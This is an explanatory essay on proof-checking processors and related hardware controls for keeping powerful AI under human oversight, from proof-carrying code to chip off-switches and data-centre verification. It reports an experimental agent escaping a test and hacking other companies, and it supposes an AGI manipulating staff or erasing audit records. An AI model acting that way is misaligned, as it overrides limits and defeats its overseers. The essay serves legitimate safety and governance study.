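# Replacing the World's Computers with Hardware That Runs Only Proven Code

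## What hardware that checks proofs is, and what it would replace

Proof-checking hardware is a processor that runs a program only after verifying an accompanying mathematical proof that the program obeys certain rules. The idea of building powerful computers this way comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they call for a worldwide industry standard for such machines, as a way to keep control of AI systems that may become far more capable than people. Their term, provably compliant hardware, covers any device that provably meets a written specification, including locks and aircraft. Their AI example is a GPU (graphics processing unit, a chip widely used for AI) that does not run unproven code.

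The computers now in use make no such check. Their processors execute whatever instructions reach them.

### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A formal specification is a rule about a system's behaviour, written in mathematical language so that a machine can check whether the system follows it. "Every address the program reads lies between these two numbers" can easily be turned into a formal specification, but "the program must respect other users' privacy" is not one. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design meets a formal specification. The proof covers all possible inputs, whereas testing tries only some of them.

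A proof in this sense is a computer file made up of steps, each of which applies one rule from a fixed list to what came before. A proof checker is a small program or circuit that checks that every step applies its rule correctly. It needs no mathematical insight, because somebody else has already chosen the steps.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If proofs used an alphabet of only two symbols, there would be 2ⁿ candidate texts of length n, which is more than 10³⁰ for n = 100. Good provers do not search blindly, but the space they search still grows about that fast, while the time needed to check one candidate can be proportional to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro's example is a checker for Metamath, a computer language for writing proofs. The checker takes about 300 lines of Python and can check proofs from anywhere in mainstream mathematics. Metamath's main collection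 holds over 40,000 proofs, built up from the axioms of set theory. A mistake in a checker could let a false theorem through, so Metamath's users run several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, according to the notes to Levien's *mmverify.py*, one of the Python checkers.

### Proof-carrying code

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, used this gap between finding and checking to run a stranger's software safely. Running an application's code inside an operating system's kernel, the core program with access to everything on the machine, can be much faster, but a fault in that code could then damage the whole system. Necula and Lee proposed proof-carrying code, a program delivered with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a given specification.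 The protocol for using it has five steps.

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It contains the rules of proof, a description of the machine's state when the program starts (the precondition), and a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement.
2. The producer writes a program, applies the procedure to it, and obtains the statement that needs proof, called the verification condition.
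3. The producer finds a proof of that statement and sends program and proof together.
4. The receiver applies the same procedure to the code that actually arrived, and so derives the verification condition afresh.
5. The receiver checks that the attached proof is a valid proof of exactly this statement. If it is, the program may run as often as anyone likes with no further checks. If not, the receiver refuses it.

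The fourth step protects the receiver from tampering. Altering the code in transit usually changes the statement that needs proof, so the old proof no longer proves it. If the altered code still passes, it also obeys the policy.

A small example shows what the receiver derives. Suppose the policy lets a program read an array A of ten numbers, in positions 0 to 9, and no other memory. A producer submits a loop that adds the numbers up:

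```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < 10:
    total = total + A[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The policy attaches one requirement to the read: when the program reads A[i], i must lie between 0 and 9. Because execution passes this point repeatedly, the producer also supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time execution reaches the top of the loop. Here 0 ≤ i ≤ 10 will do. From the code and the invariant, the receiver derives three statements:

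- On entry: 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 10.
- At the read: if 0 ≤ i ≤ 10 and i < 10, then 0 ≤ i ≤ 9.
- On repeating: if 0 ≤ i ≤ 10 and i < 10, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ 10.

All three are true of whole numbers, and each can be proved in a few lines of arithmetic. The receiver does not have to trust the invariant either, since a false invariant would make the first or the third statement false, and a false statement has no proof. If the producer had made the common mistake of writing "i ≤ 10" in the loop's test, the second statement would fail at i = 10, where the program would read past the end of the array, and the producer could not prove the program safe. When the test is correct, the same short argument works with any length n in place of 10, so it covers arrays of every size, which testing cannot do.

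Necula and Lee tried the scheme on four packet filters, small programs that a kernel runs on each incoming network packet to decide whether to deliver it to an application. Each filter had between 8 and 47 instructions. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they admitted was a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. The checker, about five pages of C code, validated each proof in roughly 1 to 2 milliseconds, so finding a proof took thousands of times as long as checking it. The approved filters ran about ten times faster than filters under the standard method, which interpreted each instruction and checked each memory access as it happened.

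Those filters contained no loops, but a network checksum routine did, and the researchers had to write its loop invariant by hand. They considered invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. In a follow-up paper, *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula doubted that proving finished programs from scratch would scale to software of realistic size. He had more hope for compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions and could generate the proof at the same time.

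### Why undecidability does not defeat the scheme

Whether a program will ever break a rule like the one about the array is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every possible program. Proof-carrying code avoids this problem because the receiver only has to check whether a particular file is a valid proof of a particular statement, which a machine can always do. The producer has to find the proof, and can spend weeks on it, buy expensive tools or ask a mathematician. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by a former doctoral student of Necula, argues that it makes sense to give the producer this work, because whoever wrote a piece of software usually understands it better than the person about to run it.

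The receiver will also reject some safe programs. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unproven conjecture in number theory and read outside the array only if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program is safe, but nobody can supply the safety proof until someone proves the conjecture, so the receiver rejects the program. The producer can fix this by adding a test before the read that stops the program if the index exceeds 9. The safety proof then becomes trivial, and the program runs slightly slower. Necula suggested adding bounds checks for this purpose. This works for memory because one comparison determines whether a read is allowed, but there is no such comparison for a rule against helping anyone build a weapon.

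### Moving the check into the chip

In the 1996 scheme, the receiver was software, so anyone able to replace the kernel could remove the check. Building the check into the circuitry prevents this. Tegmark and Omohundro give no circuit design and list the theory of provably compliant hardware among the problems still to solve. The nearest published design is in *Bouncer* (2019), where McMahan, Christensen and colleagues designed and simulated a checking unit for small embedded processors, such as those in thermostats and medical implants.

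McMahan and colleagues' unit sits between the incoming program and the memory from which the processor takes its instructions, and no other component can write to that memory. A new program passes through the unit word by word, and the processor cannot read the instruction memory until loading ends. The unit rejects the whole program if it finds a single violation, whoever wrote or signed the program. It occupies at most 0.0079 square millimetres of silicon and takes around 60 clock cycles to check each instruction, but it does this only when a program loads. McMahan and colleagues also translated the entire circuit into logic and used an automated solver to show that no sequence of inputs can produce the "passed" signal without going through the check. They then planted errors and attacks in the control program for an implantable defibrillator, and the unit caught them.

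This is good evidence that a chip can contain a check that software cannot bypass, but weaker evidence that a large AI chip could check proofs. The unit checks types, which are labels stating what kind of value each part of a program handles. Types amount to a simple, restricted kind of proof that excludes memory errors and hijacked control flow but cannot express a rule about what a program is for. The processor also has an experimental instruction set, which its designers limited to three instructions to make it easier to analyze. A large AI chip of this kind would need a general proof checker, room for much longer proofs, and a way to lock the approved code so that nobody could swap it after the check.

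An older line of research has a confusingly similar name. *Proof-Carrying Hardware* (Drzevitzky, Platzner and Kastens, 2009) applied Necula's idea to reconfigurable chips, whose circuits the owner can rewire by loading a new configuration file. The proof is about the new circuit, and the receiver checks it before loading the file. *Achieving Hardware Security for Reconfigurable Systems on Chip* (Drzevitzky and Platzner) later demonstrated the method on an abstract model of such a chip, checking that a circuit computed the same function as its specification. In this research the hardware comes with a proof, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that requires software to come with one. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extended proof-carrying code to the individual answers of an AI system, in cases where a regulator can state the rules formally, such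 as tax calculations.

### What has to be right

The guarantee holds only if the checker, the specification, the model of the hardware and the physical device are all correct. Together, these form the trusted base. The producer, the compiler, the theorem prover and any AI system that helped are outside it, so their mistakes can get a program rejected but cannot get a bad one accepted. Tegmark and Omohundro apply this principle by letting AI write the code and the proof but not the proof checker.

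The checker is probably the easiest part to get right, because it is small. The specification is harder, since even a flawless proof of the wrong theorem gives false confidence. The hardware model is always a simplification. Necula and Lee made their arithmetic rules match the processor's 64-bit registers, where numbers that grow too large wrap round to zero, but they deliberately left out the processor's cache, timing and interrupts. Such a proof cannot rule out a program that leaks a secret through its running time. An attacker with the right tools could also physically bypass the checking circuit. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that detect such an attack and erase the chip's cryptographic keys, but they list proving that the sensors would catch every physically possible attack as an unsolved problem.

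### Proofs and signatures

Many chips already reject some code based on checks other than proofs, such as digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a given file, and that anyone can check with a matching public key. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a start-up process for these two generations of AI chips that accepts only firmware (the chip's own control software) signed by Nvidia. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a small security processor starts from permanent memory inside the GPU and verifies the signature on the next piece of firmware, which then verifies and loads the main firmware.

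A signature shows that the key holder approved this exact file, but not what the file does. Necula and Lee observed that someone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one, and Necula added that even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously. Under a proof check, a program passes only if its proof is valid, no matter who wrote it. Control over what runs therefore shifts from the key holder to whoever writes the specification.

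Signatures are quicker to check than proofs and far quicker to produce, and they work for any program, including the great majority for which nobody has a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro envisage secure devices that could check signatures as well as proofs.

No AI chip on the market appears to check proofs about the programs it runs. The nearest proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would add a separate "guarantee processor" to enforce agreed limits on use. In June 2025 it was still recommending early research and development.

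### The machines it would replace

In this debate, legacy computing means existing processors and software that run code without requiring a proof. It now includes practically every phone, laptop and server. The part most relevant to AI is the AI accelerator, a processor built for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI. Most accelerators are GPUs, which perform many calculations at once where an ordinary processor performs few. Google's tensor processing units are more specialised and designed mainly for multiplying large tables of numbers.

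Accelerators train AI models and run the finished ones, which engineers call inference. During training, a model learns to recognise patterns and make predictions from very large collections of text, images or other data. Training is often the most computationally demanding part of building a model, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress. During inference, the model takes in new data, such as a user's question, and produces an answer.

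Training a neural network produces its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network does. The program that multiplies these numbers together can be short, and much the same program can run a harmless model or a dangerous one. A proof about the model's behavior would therefore have to cover the weights as well as the code.

Some developers keep their weights private and let customers use the model only through a website or similar interface. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall weights once they are published. A downloaded copy will run on any legacy machine with enough memory and speed, and a check built into newer chips won't stop it.

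## The case for replacing all powerful computers

Tegmark and Omohundro argue for putting a proof checker into every powerful computer. They expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can think about as well as people in every field. They also take seriously forecasts that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, will follow within a few years. They ask what would still protect people if such a system, or somebody using one, tried to cause a catastrophe.

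### An adversary that looks for every flaw

A designer with a security mindset plans for the strongest possible attacker instead of the typical one. Tegmark and Omohundro think a superintelligent attacker would very probably find any flaws in a system, and they expect every AGI to hack at least as well as the best human hackers.

In online forum comments from around August 2024, Omohundro cited Rowhammer as a hardware example. A program that repeatedly reads the same memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells, and attackers can use this to extract cryptographic keys. The program does nothing the chip's digital design forbids, because the fault lies in the electrical layer underneath. Denser memory chips make the problem worse, and he judged that attackers were defeating the human-designed fixes.

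There is now evidence of AI systems doing this kind of work unprompted. By July 2026 OpenAI had disclosed that one of its experimental agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked several other companies. Tegmark said in *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a Democracy Now! interview from that month, that the agent had spent four and a half days on its task before it worked out that hacking was the best way to finish it. The incident makes a tireless automated attacker plausible. Assuming that an attacker will find every flaw goes much further, but defenders who cannot predict which flaws an AI will find have some reason to plan for that case.

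No intelligence can get a false theorem past a correct proof checker or break the laws of physics. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that by "provable" he meant that physical law would make the harm impossible, not that the evidence would persuade a judge. Against a superintelligent adversary, he said, "trying is not enough". Omohundro (2024), in *Provable AI Safety*, called physics and mathematical proof the only two guaranteed principles for constraining powerful AGI.

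This assumes that people know the laws of physics well enough. Omohundro relies on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. The claim excludes extreme settings such as black holes, and energies above 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts, so chips, locks and viruses fall well within the range. However, engineers work with simpler models built on these laws, and an adversary can exploit the simplifications. Omohundro gives the example of a steel beam that somebody has secretly weakened during manufacture, so that the engineer's formulas no longer describe it.

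Tegmark and Omohundro therefore conclude that people should rely only on proven limits, because a clever adversary can manufacture evidence such as test results and good track records.

### What Gödel's theorem adds

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that a safety rule without a proof must be breakable. They base this on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, a different result from his better-known incompleteness theorem.

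The completeness theorem is about first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. A model of a list of axioms T is any structure in which all the axioms are true. According to the theorem, if a statement S is true in every model of T, then S has a proof from T. Equivalently, if S has no proof from T, then S is false in at least one model of T.

Let T describe a computer and its program, and let S be the statement that the program never enters a forbidden state. If S has no proof from T, then something that fits the description enters a forbidden state, though it may not be the actual computer. For example, the usual axioms for whole numbers also have models containing extra, infinitely large "numbers", and a statement can be false in those models but true for all the ordinary numbers.

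This is why Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have only finitely many states. A description of a finite machine can be so complete that all its models are copies of that machine, and then the failure happens in the machine itself. The same conclusion follows without Gödel:

- List every state the machine can reach from its starting state, under every possible sequence of inputs. The list is finite.
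- If a forbidden state is on the list, the inputs that lead to it are a way to break the rule.
- If no forbidden state is on the list, the list itself is a proof that the rule holds.

So for a fully described finite machine, either a proof or a violation always exists. But one gigabyte of memory holds 8 billion bits, which allows 2^8,000,000,000 states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. No computer could ever write out a proof that lists them all. Much shorter proofs often exist, like the few lines of arithmetic that covered every length in the array example, but the theorem does not guarantee one.

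In practice, a missing proof may only mean that the search for one was too short. For example, a program that looks for a counterexample to a conjecture in number theory can test only finitely many numbers on a machine with limited memory. If it never finds a counterexample, a proof of that fact exists, but the shortest proof might be little more than a record of the entire search.

A missing proof may also mean that the rule is stricter than safety requires. Suppose an electronic lock opens only for a secret key of 128 random bits, and the rule is that no stranger ever opens it. As the theorem predicts, this unprovable rule can be broken, because a stranger could guess the key. But an attacker making a trillion guesses a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every key, so the lock is safe in practice. The sensible fix is a weaker rule that limits the probability of a break-in. Tegmark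 and Omohundro list methods for proving such limits among the problems they want researchers to solve.

The lock also shows that a flaw can exist that no adversary can find. The theorem therefore supports a weaker claim than theirs, which is that without a proof nobody can be certain a violation is impossible. For a system that could kill everyone, this may be reason enough to refuse unproven code. But this argument from caution depends on how much useful, harmless software the refusal would block.

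### A global standard and a legal duty

Under the plan, AI first discovers useful algorithms and knowledge, then rewrites them as proof-carrying code. Meanwhile, industry adopts the global standard for proof-checking machines, which covers operating systems as well as hardware and sets stricter specifications for greater risks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the powerful programs people finally deploy will generally not be neural networks.

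Tegmark and Omohundro model their legal proposal on drug regulation. In the United States, a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug meets safety standards before selling it. Society would likewise agree on safety standards for AI, and the law would require every provider of "sufficiently powerful hardware" to ensure that its machines run only code that comes with a proof of compliance. They compare this automatic enforcement to a law of nature, because a compliant GPU could not run forbidden code, just as a perpetual motion machine cannot exist.

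The safeguard has to be in hardware because a rule for developers restrains only those who obey it, and published weights cannot be taken back. Every copy of a model still needs a processor, so if all powerful processors run only proven code, a malicious user who downloads a model has no processor that will run a dangerous version of it.

The assumption that an adversary will find any flaw is also the best argument for universal coverage. Under that assumption, any powerful computer that can run unproven code is a flaw, and its owner and location make little difference. If a standard covered only nine in ten powerful computers, the adversary would look for the remaining tenth.

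Tegmark and Omohundro do not define "sufficiently powerful", so it is unclear whether the plan covers a few thousand data centres or every good gaming computer. They also give no procedure for machines that people already own, which a duty on providers would not cover.

### Provable contracts

Besides checking programs, Tegmark and Omohundro want to guard the devices through which an AI could do physical harm. They propose using "provable contracts", which are formal rules that secure hardware enforces by checking for compliance before an action takes place. The idea generalizes the smart contract, a program on a blockchain such as Ethereum that carries out a cryptocurrency transaction when its conditions hold.

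Suppose a laboratory machine that makes DNA operates under such a contract. To order a sequence, a person or an AI must submit a proof that the order meets the contract's safety rule. The machine checks the proof and makes the DNA only if the proof is valid, so the safeguard does not depend on the customer's honesty. The hard part is writing a rule that separates dangerous sequences from useful ones.

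Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the whole network with a terrorist group that uses AGI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it, releases it from drones and spreads propaganda through automated accounts. Under their plan:

- the design software refuses to produce the virus without a proof that it is safe for people;
- data-centre GPUs refuse to run uncertified AI programs;
- chip factories cannot sell GPUs that lack the check;
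- the DNA machine refuses the order;
- the drones refuse to fly;
- the propaganda accounts fail because they cannot prove that a human runs them.

The group has to get past all of these barriers, so a gap in one need not make the plan fail. This redundancy makes the plan more robust than a single check in a GPU. It also means the plan involves far more equipment than just computers.

Besides checking proofs, contracts on GPUs could restrict when and where code runs. Tegmark and Omohundro credit Anthony Aguirre with the idea of a chip that needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep working. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would pass them on to its machines. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could shut the project down by not issuing more. Other contracts could give a program an expiry date or let a chip work only in certain places.

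Rules also have to change over time. A provable meta-contract sets formal limits on how people may create or alter other contracts. It might specify a voting procedure, for example, or require every contract to obey local law. The highest-level meta-contract might contain basic human values that all other contracts must respect. Whoever controlled that level would have great power over the world's machines. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize at least part of this danger, warning that technical safety work will be useless if the first company to build superintelligence captures its national government.

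The proposal relies on hardware to enforce the rules because people make poor guards against a superintelligence. An AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the staff of a missile base, and the fewer people a decision depends on, the easier it is to target them.

### What comes first, and what it could be worth

Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic. They would then turn to the GPUs that run AGI, the factories that make them, and those factories' supply chains. They add that controlling the chip sector could also limit how fast the most advanced AI develops. This order is sensible even for someone who doubts the rest of the plan, because better laboratory security is useful whether or not anyone replaces the world's computers.

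They note that the world's economic output in 2023 was about $105 trillion, and ask whether human survival justifies spending $1 trillion on the replacement, about 1% of that output, or $50 trillion, nearly half. They do not estimate what the replacement would cost.

As a rough calculation, suppose human survival is worth only the next thirty years of world output at the 2023 level, or $3,150 trillion. Spending $1 trillion then pays off if it lowers the risk of extinction by just over 0.03 percentage points, and spending $50 trillion pays off at about 1.6 points. Anyone who puts the risk at 10% or more would find even $50 trillion reasonable, provided the hardware removed a good part of that risk. Price is therefore a weak objection to the plan for people who already fear extinction. The more important question is whether the plan would work, which can't be judged from the size of the world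 economy.

### Why alignment, law and a pause seem insufficient

AI companies try to make their models behave well through alignment training, which often uses people's judgements of a model's answers to adjust its weights. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this valuable but inadequate. They cite a theoretical result that adversarial prompts can still trigger a bad behaviour if training makes it rarer without removing it. Safety tests are similarly limited, since they can reveal problems but cannot show that none remain.

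Relying on companies to be careful is not enough either, because not everyone is careful. After Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, the weights leaked within a week. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that normal political and corporate processes cannot stop such problems. They also worry that competition leads companies and countries to take risks that all of them would be better off avoiding.

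Omohundro extended the argument to lawsuits in his 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*. Liability law lets victims sue a company whose product harms them, which gives the company a reason to make it safe. Omohundro argues that this will fail with AGI, which could erase audit records and hide where it came from. Open models make the problem worse because victims may have nobody to sue. Meta reported more than a billion downloads of its Llama models, and people can retrain them on ordinary video cards. Omohundro also rejects the common proposal to keep a human in the loop, since people are too slow to supervise an AGI and too easy to manipulate.

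Omohundro signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development and said a pause would be great if it were possible. He did not think the letter had slowed development. He expected at best a short delay, because any pause would be unstable, and thought the delay would have lasting value only if people used it to prepare provable safety.

These criticisms are strong against anyone who claims that training, law or a pause guarantees safety, but few people claim this. Tegmark and Omohundro say that supporters of other approaches should explain in detail how those approaches would guarantee success. Yet their own guarantee depends on technology that does not yet exist, and their paper ends with thirteen groups of research problems. A fair comparison would look at the risk that remains under each approach, including theirs, and would count the years before the new hardware is in place.

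### What the authors have asked for since 2023

Both men have continued to argue for mathematical proof but have said much less about universal hardware. In 2024 they and fifteen others published a paper on AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) described a family of approaches, and Omohundro later wrote that it covered a wider range of guarantees than the 2023 plan.

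In August 2024, Omohundro still considered hardware central. He wrote that provable protections for the hardware AI runs on would allow "hard controls" on how much computing AI systems could use and on their ability to copy themselves. Some of the stable futures he could imagine had an absolute limit on the world's total computing. He conceded that the transition might involve "great hardship and loss of life".

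In his 2025 essay, Omohundro instead recommends looking at solutions in which only some of the hardware has to be trustworthy, because hardware costs much more to change than software and it is hard to secure a device that an adversary physically holds. Provable contracts would control an AGI's access to the software, machines and networks it acts on. He argues that a model generally causes harm through its actions in the world and not merely by running.

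He writes that with such contracts, people could get trustworthy results from untrusted AGIs, on untrusted hardware, in untrusted countries. For example, a foreign data centre could write control software for a dam and supply a proof that the program will never open all the gates at once. The dam's operators could then check the proof on their own secure machine, regardless of what kind of computer produced it.

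This protects the operators from bad software, but it does not stop the data centre from using the same computers for something else. The 2023 plan restricted both what powerful computers could run and what dangerous devices could do. The essay keeps the restriction on devices and largely drops the one on computers. That removes the need to replace every powerful processor, but Omohundro still calls for a radical change in infrastructure, because everything an AI could use to cause a catastrophe would need a secure gatekeeper.

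Tegmark has kept his technical work on proof mostly separate from his political work. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes that instead of deploying their most powerful neural networks, developers should use them to discover algorithms and then have AI turn these into formally verified software. It reports encouraging early results with this method. The abstract of his September 2026 talk, *Neural network interpretability* (Tegmark, 2026), describes AI systems that export what they have learned into verified code, much as a person can write down a method they know. Neither proposal calls for all powerful hardware to check proofs.

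Tegmark wants governments to prohibit superintelligence for now. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, of which he is president, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. He defended the statement against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, in a debate on The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball objected that no legislature could define superintelligence without banning useful systems too. Tegmark replied that the law would not need a definition, because it could list the harms society will not accept and require companies to show independent experts, with numbers, that the risk of each is small enough.

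He compared this to the rules for nuclear reactors, which he said require a company to calculate, before it starts building, that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. This standard is lower than the 2023 paper's because it allows a small calculated risk instead of requiring impossibility. Tegmark had already accepted the lower standard in his 2023 talk, where he said that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. Licensing also depends on the political processes that he and Omohundro had considered inadequate, and it binds companies but does not physically stop anyone who already has a copy of a model.

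In his July 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, Tegmark asked for safety standards like those for medicines and a "red line" against AI that improves itself without human help. He thought the United States and China could agree on limits because neither government wants to lose control to machines. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would prohibit superintelligent AI. Any such ban would need a way to detect or prevent secret development. Proof-checking hardware could be one, but he did not propose it in the debate or the interview.

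## The case for controlling only the largest AI sites

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive accelerator chips, which very few companies can make. Several groups of researchers have concluded that governments could get useful assurance by monitoring the sites where these chips are concentrated, and could leave the world's phones, laptops and ordinary servers alone. Most of their designs measure how much computing a site has done or confirm that it ran the job it declared, and none requires a proof that every program is safe.

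### Guarantees for a limited range of AI

Even some people who work on proofs have narrower aims than the 2023 plan. Nora Ammann, of the British research funding agency ARIA, helped write the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) defended the approach by stating its purpose more precisely.

Under this approach, a powerful AI can act on the world only through a verifier, which checks each proposed output against a safety specification and a world model. The world model is a mathematical description of the setting where the output will take effect. It can be cautious instead of exact. For example, it can show that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The guarantee can also be probabilistic, such as a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1%.

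Ammann applies this only to systems within a limited band of capability. The band starts with systems that could greatly help a rogue group cause large-scale harm. It ends below systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles purely by computation, which she does not claim the approach would contain. The upper limit makes sense because a proof based on a world model does not cover physics that the model leaves out. The 2023 plan set no such limit.

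She also says the approach does not guarantee "100% safety" and will not eliminate every AI risk. It suits fields with well-understood science, such as running electrical grids or supply chains. She does not think it suits chatbots, because formally specifying safety for open-ended conversation seems intractable.

She expects the largest gain to come from securing critical infrastructure. If engineers rebuilt the software of power grids, water supplies and transport systems with proofs that it has no exploitable bugs, attackers would have less to break into. This protection works whatever computer the attack comes from, and it grows with each system that engineers secure.

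The other large gain is in agreements between parties that do not trust each other, because each side can check a proof for itself. Ammann's examples include showing that a computer cluster stayed within an agreed amount of computing when it trained a model. Test results are harder to share this way, since the other side may not believe them without seeing commercial or strategic secrets.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had earlier given a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replied that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the agenda is feasible, but to the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. He called the agenda "vaporware". His first point is a fair reason not to stretch Ammann's claims. A verified power grid would be valuable, but it would not make a general-purpose AI safe for other uses.

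### A processor that checks the rules

A proof about a machine is useful to an inspector only if it describes the machine that is actually in the data centre. Ammann suggests that special hardware could establish this link, and she had already worked on a design for it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed adding a rule-checking device, usually called flexHEG, to each AI accelerator. FlexHEG is a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a feature built into or around a chip that reports on or limits the chip's use. Petrie and Aarne (2025) worked out the engineering choices in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

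1. A secure enclosure holds the accelerator, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor". If the device only has to report on past use, it is enough that tampering leaves visible evidence. If it also has to enforce rules in future, the enclosure must react to tampering by erasing its secret keys and permanently disabling the accelerator.
2. The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world. It can read, encrypt or block whatever goes in or out.
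3. The processor keeps a record of what the accelerator computes, so that the owner can later support a claim about it.
4. Software on the processor compares the computation with the agreed rules. Because this happens automatically inside the enclosure, an auditor can learn that a job complied without seeing the model or its training data.
5. The parties to an agreement can change the rules by issuing new software. The processor installs it only if enough of them have signed it, for example any five out of seven.

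Suppose several governments agree to cap the computing used to train any one model. The standard unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A large training run spreads its FLOPs over thousands of chips, so the guarantee processors have to identify one another, exchange authenticated messages and add up their counts without double-counting. An inspector would then see only a trustworthy total.

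Petrie and colleagues list other possible rules. The processor could limit the size of a training dataset, require an unexpired licence for big jobs, or require safety tests at set points in a large training run. It could also encrypt a model's weights so that they work only on other flexHEG devices. This would protect the weights even outside the data centre where the model was trained, because a leaked copy of the encrypted weights would be useless on an ordinary computer.

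Updates create a political problem as well as a technical one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might stop working unless its owner installs an update every three months or so. This would keep the rules current but give whoever signs the updates a lot of power. To guard against misuse of that power, they would always let owners revert to a permanent, minimal set of rules, which might only limit how many chips can work together. The design would be open source, and the device would never report to anyone without its owner's knowledge.

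FlexHEG checks the amount of computing and facts about the job, such as which data or training method it used, but it does not check a proof that the program is safe to run. The guarantee processor can run general-purpose software, which could in principle include a proof checker, but someone would still have to write the specification and find the proofs. FlexHEG does not cover accelerators outside an enclosure.

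That gap would take years to close if manufacturers built the device into new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would displace older ones from frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. The older chips would still exist but would no longer be competitive for the most advanced training. Adding devices to chips already in service would be faster, though an added part is easier to separate from the chip than a built-in one. Petrie and Aarne wanted a version ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

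*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that putting all enforcement in one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure, although one component in an enclosure is easier to protect physically.

### Off-switches spread through the chip

One way to avoid a single point of failure is to repeat the safeguard thousands of times. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering small "security blocks" across an accelerator, each with a minor but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block does its job only while it has permission, and if many blocks stopped, the chip's results would be worthless.

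When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it, probably through the owner, to whichever authority approves the block's use. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature, adds a fixed amount to its allowance, and subtracts one for every operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops until a new licence arrives.

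Each request contains a new number, called a nonce, so an old licence can't be reused. The nonce has 128 bits, and Petrie calculates that the chance of a repeat is negligible even after trillions of licences. The chip also doesn't need to receive an "off" signal, so a stolen chip kept offline will still run out of permission to operate.

The blocks appear to need little chip area. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI accelerator. Petrie has published an architecture and a security analysis, so these figures are design estimates, not measurements from a finished chip.

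The off-switch checks only whether a chip is authorised, so a chip with a valid licence will run dangerous programs as well as harmless ones. The off-switch's value therefore depends on how the authority decides which owners get licences, as it does for the token-fed chip in the 2023 plan. Petrie leaves that decision to regulators or to the members of an international agreement.

Petrie mainly wants to stop the unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, meaning 10,000 or more, so someone who got a single chip working would not defeat his purpose. However, the blocks have to be part of the original circuit, so the design can cover only future generations of accelerators. Petrie earlier proposed an off-switch that uses the security hardware in existing chips and needs only new firmware. It would be quicker to introduce but less secure.

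### Checking data centres that already exist

Governments could also leave the accelerators as they are and monitor the buildings around them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) used existing research and 18 expert interviews to work out how. They considered only jobs that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared jobs were described truthfully and followed the rules, that known data centres were not running anything else, and that no large sites were missing from the declarations.

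Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside AI chips, added devices that record network traffic, added sensors that measure quantities such as electricity use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors can use the sensors' power readings to estimate how much computing a site did, then compare that estimate with the total for all the jobs the site declared.

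To check a declared job, inspectors can have part of it run again. The main tool is a hash, a short number computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal the file's contents. In outline, the procedure is this:

- The operator declares the site, its chips and the jobs they run.
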